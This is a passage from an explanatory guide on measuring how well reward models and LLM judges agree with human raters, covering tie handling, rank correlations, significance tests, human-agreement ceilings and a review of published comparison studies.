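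How ties are treated can matter more than the difference between two models. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, studied assistants that ask users to clarify ambiguous questions. To check the LLM judge that scored the assistants' final answers, they had eight people compare 12 pairs of answers each. The raters called the two answers equally good in 39 of the 96 comparisons. Their preference matched the judge's scores in 41 of the other 57.

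| Treatment of the 39 ties | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 41/57 | 71.9% |
| Give half credit | (41 + 19.5)/96 | 63.0% |
| Count them as mismatches | 41/96 | 42.7% |

The researchers report 71.9%, with a 95% interval from 59% to 82%, and state that it applies only when a person sees a difference. It is a reasonable estimate of how often the judge picks the better answer when there is one. The 63.0% figure is the expected result if a coin toss had settled each tie, so it is more useful for predicting how often the judge would match a forced choice between answers like these. The 42.7% figure is too harsh a measure unless the judge could also have declared ties.

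### Pairwise accuracy and rank correlation

With two answers per question, pairwise accuracy is all the team needs. With longer rankings, studies often report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model's order matches people's and −1 if it is the exact reverse. Kendall's tau counts pairs:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order)/all pairs

Suppose people rank four answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and a reward model ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4. Four answers form six pairs, and the model orders five of them as people do, reversing only the pair of 2 and 3. Tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, and pairwise accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy, minus one.

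Spearman's rho uses the distance d between each answer's two ranks:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²)/(n(n² − 1))

Here answers 2 and 3 have each moved one place, so rho is 1 − 6 × 2/(4 × 15) = 0.80. Rho squares the distances, so a single large misplacement lowers it more than it lowers tau. If the model ranks the answers 2, 3, 4, 1, with the best one last and the others in order, tau is 0 and rho is −0.2. When agreement is good, rho is usually larger than tau, so comparing one study's tau with another's rho is a mistake.

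Correlations from short rankings are unstable. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (Gan, Mooney et al., 2025) compared three LLM judges with four people experienced in data science. For each judge, the people compared five reports that ranged from its lowest score to its highest. On one dataset, the average tau was 0.40, 0.45 and 0.55 for the three judges, and the best judge's tau varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.30. Five reports form only ten pairs, so reversing one pair changes tau by 0.2. The 0.15 gap between the best and worst judges is therefore less than one pair per person. A random order of five reports would reach a tau of 0.6 or more 12% of the time.

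### Single answers and whole systems

The comparisons so far are at the instance level, answer by answer. A system-level comparison averages each system's scores over many questions, ranks the systems by their averages, and compares that ranking with the human ranking.

System-level figures are usually higher because many errors cancel out. Suppose people prefer system M's answer to system N's on 60% of questions, and a reward model matches them on 65% of pairs, whichever system they preferred. It then scores M higher on 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 53% of questions. Over 300 questions, it would place M ahead of N about 84% of the time, and over 1,000 questions about 97% of the time. A reward model can thus rank systems well even if it is mediocre at comparing single answers. Hwang and colleagues found a smaller effect with ScholarQA-CS2, where the correlation with people was 0.40 by system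 and 0.25 by instance.

Errors that consistently favour one system don't average out over more questions. If a reward model scores answers higher for containing tables, and only system M uses tables, adding questions will make the wrong ranking look more certain.

System-level figures also rest on few systems. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five LLM judges each judged up to 4,000 comparisons among nine systems. The median kappa between a judge's verdicts and people's votes was only 0.217, but the median tau between a judge's ranking of the systems and the human ranking was 0.667. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.667 means the two rankings agreed on the order of 30 pairs. The two best judges had a tau of 0.889, or 34 pairs. The worst had 0.167, or 21 pairs, which is barely better than chance. Both medians fell below the minimums the researchers had set in advance,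 0.6 for kappa and 0.8 for tau.

A reward model can be better than another at ordering pairs of answers but worse at ranking systems. On the English prompts in a test by Frick and colleagues, InternLM2-20B-Reward ordered 63.1% of answer pairs correctly, compared with 58.4% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. But the Skywork model's ranking of systems had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, compared with 0.86 for the InternLM model's. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) ranked LLM judges by both kinds of test, and the rankings differed substantially even when both tests used the same human judgments.

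A team that wants to rank chatbots should therefore test at the system level. The instance level matters more for training, which depends on how the reward model orders answers from the same language model. The team in the example is testing X and Y for use in training, so its main result should be pairwise accuracy.

### Whether X is really better than Y

X is right on 72% of the pairs and Y on 67%. Both models judged the same pairs, so the team can line up their results:

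| | Y right | Y wrong |
|---|---|---|
| X right | 171 | 45 |
| X wrong | 30 | 54 |

Only the 75 pairs that one model got right and the other got wrong show which is better. If the models were equally good, each would be the only one right on about half of those. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that:

z = (45 − 30)/√(45 + 30) = 15/8.66 = 1.73

By the usual standard, a team can call a difference established only if z exceeds 1.96. If X and Y were equally good, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance in roughly one study in ten. The 95% interval for X's lead runs from about −0.6 to 10.6 percentage points. X is probably better, but the team can't rule out that the two are equal.

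The difference between the two accuracies has a margin of error of 5.6 points, which takes into account that both models were right or wrong on many of the same pairs. A common mistake is to treat the accuracies as if they came from separate samples, which would give a margin of 7.4 points.

If the same rates held, the z-statistic for the lead would just reach 1.96 with about 385 pairs. The team would need about 780 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 5 points.

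### Resampling by question

McNemar's test assumes the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same question are not. The bootstrap can handle this. The team draws 300 questions at random from its 300, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time it draws a question, it includes all of that question's pairs. It then calculates X's lead over Y, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. With one pair per question, this gives nearly the same interval as the formula.

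The margin of error on CheemsBench depends on how much a model's errors cluster by prompt. For a model with 75% accuracy, treating the 7,838 pairs as independent gives a margin of 1.0 percentage point. If all the pairs from a prompt were right or wrong together, the sample would in effect be the 1,146 prompts, and the margin would be 2.5 points. The actual margin lies between these values, and the published results suggest that errors do cluster. Wen and colleagues also report exact match, the share of prompts on which a model orders every pair correctly. The best existing reward model overall, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, ordered 75.4% of these pairs correctly and had an exact match of 32.9%. With about seven pairs per prompt, independent errors would give an exact match of roughly 15%. Prompts with few untied pairs may explain part of the gap.

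Resampling questions estimates only how much the result varies with the choice of questions, so a second panel of raters might still give a different result.

### How high a perfect model could score

X's 72% could be poor or nearly perfect, depending on why the raters disagree. The experts who compared research reports in the previous section agreed on 71.4% of comparisons, which has two very different possible explanations.

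In the noisy-rater account, every pair has a right answer, and each rater finds it with probability p. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.714

This gives p = 0.827. The majority of three raters is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.92

A model that always scored the correct answer higher would match the reference labels on 92% of pairs, because the majority of annotators chose the wrong answer in the other 8%.

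In the coin-flip account, a share c of pairs is clear to everyone, and on the rest each rater effectively tosses a coin. Raters agree on all the clear pairs and half of the others:

c + (1 − c)/2 = 0.714

This gives c = 0.428. Coin flips decide the remaining 57.2% of pairs, so even the best possible model would match only half of those on average. Its expected agreement is therefore 42.8% + 28.6%, or about 71%.

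The human ceiling is thus 92% in one account and 71% in the other. Three raters can't show which is right. With two options, their votes can only be unanimous or split two to one, and both accounts predict that 57% of pairs will be unanimous. Five raters can split in three ways, and the accounts then make different predictions:

| Votes | Noisy raters | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 39% | 46% |
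| 4 to 1 | 41% | 18% |
| 3 to 2 | 20% | 36% |

Lone dissenters are more common if raters make occasional mistakes than if the pairs are toss-ups, which tend to produce close splits. The team could collect two extra votes on each of 60 randomly chosen pairs (120 votes in all). It would then expect about 24 four-to-one splits if raters make occasional mistakes and about 11 if the pairs are toss-ups, a large enough difference to distinguish the two explanations.

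If raters disagree because of noise, adding more of them also raises the maximum agreement a model can reach with their majority. A perfect model would match the majority of five noisy raters 96% of the time, but extra votes don't make a true toss-up easier to predict.

*TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, uses the noisy-rater account with three options. It calculates from 71.7% agreement between raters that each was right 83.9% of the time. A model that agreed with people 60.3% of the time would then have been right on about 68.9% of comparisons. The researchers' prediction of how often three raters would all agree was close to the observed 59.0%, but this is weak support for the account because coin flips between two of the three options would predict 57.5%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) also warns that such ceilings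 depend on the estimation method and are biased when each item has few ratings.

### Is human agreement an upper bound?

Many papers treat the human agreement rate as the upper limit for a model. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* calls its experts' 71.4% agreement rate a "practical upper bound" for models trained on their preferences. Its best system matched the majority preference on 65.7% of the test pairs. The researchers conclude that the system closed most of the gap to this bound and that the remaining errors come largely from ambiguous pairs.

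That conclusion depends on the coin-flip account. Guessing would score 50%, so the system covered 73% of the distance from guessing to a ceiling of 71.4%. If the ceiling were 92%, the system would have covered only 37% of the distance, and better models would have a lot of room to improve.

The 71.4% agreement between raters is the lowest ceiling that fits the votes. Suppose a share p of all possible raters would prefer the more popular answer in a pair. Two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a model that always picks the popular answer matches a single rater with probability p, which is higher unless p is 0.5 or 1. If p is 0.8, for example, the raters agree 68% of the time and the model matches a rater 80% of the time. The model matches a majority of three raters at least as often as it matches one. If raters vote independently, any mixture of clear, difficult and disputed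 pairs that produces 71.4% agreement therefore gives a ceiling between 71% and 92%.

In the running example, the raters' 73.3% agreement puts the ceiling between 73% and 93%. X, at 72%, is therefore about 1 to 21 points below the ceiling.

These calculations measure how well a reward model predicts the raters' rankings. They don't measure technical accuracy, so if most raters make the same mistake, a model that scores the correct answer higher will lose points.

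### When a judge agrees with experts more than they agree with each other

It may seem odd that a model could agree with experts better than another expert does, but the noisy-rater account predicts it. Two experts who are each right 82.7% of the time agree on only 71.4% of pairs, because either can make a mistake. A model that was always right would agree with each of them 82.7% of the time. For two equally common labels and independent errors, the general rule is

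kappa = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

where a and b are how often the two are right. Any model that is right more often than a typical expert will therefore have a higher kappa with the experts than they have with one another.

Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) report such a case in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*. They work for Redpine, a Swedish company whose product lets AI systems search scientific papers. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as an LLM judge, checked whether answers to biomedical questions stated, contradicted or did not address the claims a good answer needed. Three experts with PhDs did the same for a blinded sample. The average kappa was 0.59 between the judge and an expert and 0.48 between two experts. If the formula applied exactly, the experts would be right about 85% of the time and the judge about 93%. Those figures are only a rough guide because there were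 three labels, one of them much more common than the others.

The researchers describe the result as "alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it". They did not declare the judge adequate because agreement among the experts fell below the minimum the researchers had set in advance. They also report that the judge matched the experts' majority on 90% of 144 claims, a figure that leaves out ten claims on which the experts' votes were tied.

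Redpine has an interest in the judge looking reliable because the judge's scores support the company's product. The judge found 80.1% of the required claims in answers written with the product, compared with 70.2% in answers that relied on web search alone. The researchers fixed their statistics and decision rules before the experts began, which counts in the study's favour. But the company has withheld the experts' labels, so outsiders can't recalculate the kappas. The experts also judged individual claims, which may be easier than deciding which of two answers is better.

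The agreement between experts can also be very easy for a model to beat. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, human raters had a kappa of 0.17 with each other, and every model's kappa with the expert was at least slightly higher. Two leading models had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, so a team that compared only models would have thought the labels far more reliable than they were.

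### Leaving one rater out

A fair comparison between a model and a human rater measures both against the same target. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an LLM judge rated 168 images. The judge's kappa with the majority of the four was 0.729, higher than the kappa between any two people. Most of this apparent advantage arose because a majority is steadier than one person and therefore easier to agree with. The judge's kappa with each person separately was between 0.53 and 0.58, while the average between two people was 0.53.

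Leave-one-out comparison avoids this problem. In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected four votes on each of 1,752 pairs of answers to everyday and scientific requests. They set one vote aside and took the most common verdict among the other three, breaking any tie at random. They then checked whether the excluded vote matched that verdict, and whether the LLM judge's did. They repeated this for each of the four votes and averaged the results.

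Human annotators matched the other annotators 67.0% of the time. The best single judge, Llama-3.1-70B, matched them 66.2% of the time on its own and 67.9% when given a human-written answer. A combination that used a different method for each type of request matched them 69.4% of the time, but this figure is probably somewhat too high because the researchers chose the best method for each type using the same data.

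The human score in a leave-one-out comparison measures how well a typical rater performs, not the highest score a model could reach, so *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports the two separately. If four raters are each right 82.7% of the time, the rater left out would match the majority of the other three about 78% of the time, while a perfect model would match it 92% of the time.

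With only three raters per pair, setting one aside leaves two, who often disagree. The team in the example would have to break those ties at random, so four or more votes per pair work better.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned leave-one-out comparison into a formal test of whether a model can replace a human rater. It needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

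1. Set one rater aside. On each item, calculate how well the model agrees with the remaining raters and how well the absent rater agrees with them.
2. Find the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the absent rater, and the share on which the rater did at least as well as the model.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of using a model.
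4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests.
5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The allowance can let the model win even when the absent rater does better more often. Suppose that on 100 pairs, the rater agrees better with the others on 20, the model does so on 15, and they are equal on 65. Ties count for both, so the rater's share is 85% and the model's is 80%. With an allowance of 0.2, which the researchers recommend when the raters are experts, the model wins if the test shows that it is less than 20 percentage points behind. Here t = (0.05 − 0.20)/0.059 = −2.5, which is significant before the correction for several tests.

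The test also gets easier when the raters disagree more, because a left-out rater who often differs from the others is easier to match. For this reason, Dorm and Vesterbacka declined to treat their result as proof of adequacy, even though both automatic judges they tested beat all three experts.

The original test also requires the same people to rate every item, which rules out many studies that draw on a large pool of specialists. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human votes on each, and replaces one with the model's verdict. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel with alpha for the mixed one. By default, the model passes if the increase in disagreement is clearly less than 10%. LLM judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, and in 95 when each used its best prompt.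 The researchers recommend the test only if alpha between people is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared judgment for a model to preserve.

The team could apply this to X. Alpha for the team's human raters is about 0.47, so disagreement is 0.53 and the permitted drop in alpha is 0.053. Replacing one vote in three with X's choice lowers alpha by about 0.04, within the limit. But with 300 pairs, the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a drop beyond the limit, so X would not pass.

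## What the comparisons have found

X's 72% in the running example would be ordinary. In the studies below, models matched people's preferences on 34% to 88% of pairs. Much of that variation comes from the choice of questions, raters and pairs, and some of the smaller differences between models are within the margin of error.

### A small reward model and GPT-4

In an early comparison from 2023, Rosset and colleagues wrote 500 research questions that call for outside evidence and have no single right answer, such as "when do cover crops reduce nitrate leaching?" Other questions were about history or society. They collected answers from seven sources. ChatGPT, GPT-4, an older OpenAI model and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, answered without searching the web. GPT-4 and Vicuna also answered after searching it, and GPT-4 wrote corrected versions of Vicuna's web-based answers. At least three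 raters compared each selected pair of answers on a six-point scale with no tie option.

Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. If this measures agreement on which answer raters preferred, and the options were balanced, two raters agreed about 71% of the time. The human ceiling would then be between 71% and 92%.

The team's reward model had only 220 million parameters. The researchers trained several versions of it on different kinds of preference pairs:

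| Model | Matched the raters' majority |
|---|---|
| Reward model, all kinds of training pairs | 66.8% |
| GPT-4 as an LLM judge | 65.4% |
| Reward model, forum votes plus two other kinds | 56.5% |
| Reward model, forum votes plus off-topic answers | 34.2% |
| Reward model, forum votes alone | 38.3% |

The version trained on forum votes alone did worse than chance. It had learned only from answers written by people, and it gave low scores to answers in ChatGPT's style. On average it ranked the older OpenAI model's answers first of the seven, while GPT-4 ranked them last. The largest improvement, from 34.2% to 56.5%, came from adding pairs of ChatGPT answers, with the one written using web sources treated as better. A reward model evidently needs training pairs that resemble the answers it will score.

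The small model's lead over GPT-4 is much less secure. GPT-4 rated 8.9% of pairs as ties, and Rosset and colleagues don't explain how they scored these. If they scored ties as mismatches, counting each tie as half a match would raise GPT-4's score to 69.9% and put it ahead. If they left ties out, the same change would lower its score to 64.0%. The tie rate is also unclear, because the paper gives two very different figures for some kinds of pair, such as 26.2% and 4.1%. The researchers don't mention blinding the raters.

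The 1.4-point lead is also small for the size of the sample. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of 0.4, which suggests about 250 pairs for each of the nine combinations of sources, or 2,250 in all. Each accuracy would then have a margin of error of about 2 points, which is larger than the lead, and the margin could be wider still because many pairs shared a question.

Both models also did worse than a rule of always picking the source that raters usually preferred, which would have been right about 71% of the time. Raters preferred GPT-4's answer to ChatGPT's in 94.0% of pairs, and most of the other combinations had a clear favourite too. The rule requires seeing the results first, but its accuracy means that much of the task was telling good systems from weaker ones.

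The raters' complaints suggest that factual accuracy played a small part in their choices. Across the comparisons, 12% to 46% of a source's answers were flagged as too broad by at least one rater, but only 2% to 13% were flagged as inaccurate. Either the answers contained few errors or the raters missed them, as raters from the same contractor often did with answers deliberately corrupted using ChatGPT.

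The small model was right 58.1% of the time on a second set of 17,622 pairs, which came from an earlier OpenAI project on answering questions with web sources. A rule that always picked the longer answer was right 56.7% of the time.

### Users' votes on mathematics and code

More recent figures come from Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to rank chatbots by combining standard tests with reward-model scores. They first checked how well two reward models predicted Arena users' votes.

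The company behind Arena built one of the two from a 32-billion-parameter language model and more than five million human preference pairs. The other, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, is one of the public models that Liu and colleagues trained. The margins in this table are calculated from the sample sizes:

| Type of question | Pairs | Arena's model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% ± 5.9 | 70.8% ± 8.1 |
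| Coding | 195 | 73.9% ± 6.2 | 57.3% ± 6.9 |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% ± 6.3 | 65.5% ± 6.6 |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% ± 4.4 | 59.6% ± 5.0 |

Arena's model leads by about 17 points in both mathematics and coding, which is too much to be due to chance. Its six-point lead on other expert questions could be due to chance. The public model's result on coding is only just distinguishable from guessing.

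Arena's model probably had an advantage because it was trained on votes from the same kind of people whose votes it had to predict. Its lead may reflect a closer fit to those users' tastes as well as better judgment of mathematics and code. Li and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear human winner, which makes the task easier than one that includes ties.

Both models did best on mathematics. Many mathematics problems have a final result that a user can check, so the votes may be more consistent there. A user who compares two programs without running them may judge them by the explanations around the code. Each pair's label seems to come from a single user, who may have asked the question because they didn't know the answer.

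### Scientists judging hypotheses

The same public reward model did no better than guessing when scientists were the raters. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 26 language models proposed hypotheses based on puzzles from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The preprints' own authors, who had deep expertise in the subject, then rated five hypotheses each, from 1 to 9, on several qualities. The 5,259 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

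The team turned the ratings into preference pairs. If a scientist rated one hypothesis 7 for novelty and another 4, a reward model had to score the first higher. The team set aside 5,000 pairs for testing and used others to train its own reward models from a 14-billion-parameter language model.

| Share of pairs ordered as the scientist did | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
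| Best public reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| LLM judge with web search (o4-mini Deep Research) | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Reward model trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Reward model trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |

The public models failed partly because their developers trained them to score how good an answer is, and a good answer need not be novel. Even among the models trained on scientists' ratings, those trained only on novelty scored 41% to 49% on feasibility. The scientists tended to judge hypotheses that resembled their own as more probable but less novel. A team that wants a reward model to reward one quality should therefore collect labels for that quality and test the model on it.

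When LLM judges scored hypotheses one at a time, they rated nearly all of them in the upper middle of the scale, so the two scores in a pair differed little. When they compared the two hypotheses directly, they agreed with the scientists on 53% to 61% of pairs, but a logically equivalent rewording of the question could change their choices.

Bao and colleagues report that their trained models exceed human agreement, which they put at 61%. That figure is how often two reviewers preferred the same paper among 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Scientists rating ideas drawn from their own work are different people doing a different task, and they might agree more or less often. Exceeding 61% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a perfect model could agree with such reviewers up to 73% of the time.

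The scientists knew that AI had written every hypothesis they rated. That shouldn't have led them to favour one over another, but it may have affected how seriously they took them all.

### Answers of similar quality

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that the scores of language models, reward models and LLM judges matched people's ratings less closely when the answers were similar in quality or when people's preferences differed. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item.

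With 25 votes per item, a near-even split is easy to tell from a clear majority, but three votes might well come out two to one in both cases.

Most of the requests were not technical, and raters may agree more often when one of two similar answers contains an error. But training mostly involves comparing similar answers from one language model, so a test that pairs strong systems with weak ones probably overstates how well a reward model will perform in training.

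### Proposals for AI safety research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Research proposals have no answer key, and experts disagree about them a lot. The test comes from a fellowship programme at Anthropic and evaluates LLM judges, not trained reward models.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One question was what research could help anticipate attacks that nobody had designed a test for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four of them judging each question's proposals. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

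Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion group. They also asked the researchers how confident they were.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

The team attributes the rise from 53% to 68% to discussion and the confidence filter together, but the table gives more support to the filter. Across all confidence levels, agreement was slightly lower after discussion than before. Among strongly held preferences, it rose from 59% to 68%, but these figures are based on 76 and 65 comparisons, and the nine-point difference has a margin of error of about 16 points.

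Recordings of the discussions help explain why researchers disagreed. The most common reason (23%) was different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, which discussion can't settle without an experiment. In 21% of cases, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal, which discussion can quickly correct, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work.

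For the final test, the team kept only pairs on which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Each label is one researcher's preference, not a majority vote.

Often nobody else had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team estimated human accuracy by drawing a score for each proposal at random from the other discussion group and checking which proposal scored higher. This matched the label on 77% of the 85 pairs that could be checked without a tie. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

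Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 language models, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the weakest matched them about 41% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is 10 points. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers has a margin of about 13 points. These margins should be wider, because the same proposals recur in several pairs.

Picking the top score out of 19 also biases it upward. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the luckiest would have been expected to score between 57% and 60%. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some evidence that it wasn't just lucky. With more reasoning effort, its accuracy rose by the same amount, from 46% to 58%, when it scored proposals one at a time.

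The models also often focused on how well a proposal answered the original question, though they, like the researchers, had been instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals came from the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

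One objection to the comparison is that neither side had a fair chance to form an opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models had no web search and nobody to discuss the proposals with. The comparison is therefore between people after a short discussion (77%) and models working alone (60%). With a day per proposal, the researchers might have changed many of the labels, especially where they hadn't known about earlier work.

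Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%, so the weakest model's 41% isn't evidence that it consistently preferred proposals the researchers disliked.

### Questions that a judge cannot answer

In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick and colleagues had people mark 1,200 language-model answers as correct or incorrect, then asked LLM judges to do the same. The questions included a new, difficult set on business and finance. The judges could have high overall agreement with people even though they did much worse on questions they couldn't answer correctly themselves.

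Suppose a judge can answer 80% of the questions in a test. It agrees with experts on 95% of the answers to those questions and on 60% of the answers to the rest, so its overall agreement is 88%. If a company then uses it on harder questions, of which it can answer only 30%, its agreement falls to about 71%.

Krumdick and colleagues recommend giving the judge a correct answer written by a person. A weaker judge with a good reference answer agreed with people more than a stronger judge did when it had only a reference written by a language model. This is only a partial remedy, because judges sometimes ignore reference answers.

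X only returns scores, so the team in the example would have to put questions to the language model that X was built from. If that model gives 0 °C as the freezing point of the liquid in a lithium-ion battery, X may well give a higher score to the answer that repeats the error. The team could report X's accuracy separately for questions that the underlying model gets right and those it gets wrong.

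### Whether agreement predicts anything further

Developers test reward models against people mainly because they hope that a reward model that agrees with people will train a better language model. Frick and colleagues tested this directly in 2024 with their Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark. One part contains public votes on pairs of chatbot answers, and the other contains correct and incorrect answers that a program can check, on subjects including mathematics, code and graduate-level science.

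The researchers scored a small number of reward models on both parts. They then used each one to train a separate copy of the same language model, and had the public vote on the trained models' answers. A reward model's pairwise accuracy on the public's earlier votes was the best single predictor of how well its trained model did. Accuracy on checkable answers was a weaker predictor, and mathematics was the most informative subject. A reward model's accuracy in ranking whole systems predicted almost nothing, which is a further reason to judge X and Y by pairwise accuracy.

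The comparison favoured the votes, though, because the researchers also measured the final outcome by public vote. If they had counted how many technical questions each trained model got right, accuracy on checkable answers might have predicted the outcome better. The experiment is good evidence that matching people's preferences produces a model that people prefer, but weaker evidence that it produces a model that is correct.

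In 2025, Malik and colleagues compared reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 with their results in two uses. When a reward model only picked the best of several finished answers, its score was a good guide to the results. When the reward model guided training, a low score usually meant poor results, but a high score didn't guarantee good ones. Reward models worked better in training if they came from the same family as the language model being trained.

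*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) offers part of the explanation. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on how far apart they are. If a reward model ranks four answers perfectly but scores them 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03, the scores provide very little training signal because the best answer scores barely higher than the worst. A less accurate model that scores the same answers 0, 1, 3 and 2 may lead to faster training. The paper proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if its scores vary too little. The spread depends on which language model writes the answers, so a reward model can work well for training one language model but poorly for another.

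The two reward models in DualEval allow a different check, which is whether higher accuracy on pairs leads to a better ranking of chatbots. Li and colleagues ranked 18 language models using each reward model's scores alone, then compared the rankings with Arena's public ones:

| Correlation with Arena's public ranking | Arena's reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.85 | 0.51 |
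| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Other expert knowledge | 0.87 | 0.25 |

The more accurate reward model also ranked systems better in every subject. But the public model's ranking was worst on other expert questions, even though its accuracy on pairs was eight points higher there than in coding. Accuracy on a couple of hundred pairs therefore seems to be a rough guide to how well a reward model will rank systems. Adding the results of standard tests with known answers raised the public model's correlations to between 0.66 and 0.79.

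Some researchers measure results instead of agreement with people. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had language models choose and interpret experiments on eight AI research problems while a fixed coding system carried them out. The best human expert's attempt used an estimated 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same result (interval 1.15 to 4.37). This contrasts with the near-chance scores on TASTE, but Opus 5.5 wasn't in that comparison, and choosing the next experiment with results in hand is a different skill from judging a written plan. Still, a model may disagree with researchers about proposals without being a poor researcher.

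### Why the results don't form a league table

The same public Skywork model scored 71% on mathematics, 57% on coding and 49% on the novelty of hypotheses. Because scores can vary this much between tests, a ranking that combined figures from different studies would mostly reflect which test each model had taken, rather than which model judges technical answers best.

The studies differ in whose verdict counts, which pairs they keep and what they use as the human figure:

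| | Whose verdict counts | Doubtful pairs | Human figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosset and colleagues | Majority of at least three raters | Raters had to choose | Kappa of 0.42 |
| Li and colleagues | Users of Arena | Left out if users declared a tie | None |
| Bao and colleagues | The author of the related preprint | Left out if the ratings were equal | 61%, from conference reviewers |
| Baig and colleagues | One researcher, after a discussion | Left out unless confidence was strong and the gap was wide | 77%, from the other discussion group |

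A majority vote is easier to match than one person's verdict, and leaving out doubtful pairs also raises accuracy, so a model could score higher against Rosset and colleagues' raters than against one preprint author without being any better at judging science. The human figures are also hard to compare, because the 61% includes close decisions between papers and the 77% comes from pairs chosen because one researcher saw a large difference.

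The models' tasks also differed. GPT-4 received all the answers to a question together, while the small reward model scored each one alone. The LLM judges in TASTE usually received both proposals, whereas reward models in the other studies never compared answers directly.

A ranking is fair only if every model judges the same pairs in the same way. The team in the example can run a well-known public reward model on its 300 pairs, alongside X and Y, as a reference point. If that model scores 70%, X's 72% is unimpressive, however it compares with published figures. If it scores 55%, the questions are probably hard and X is doing well.
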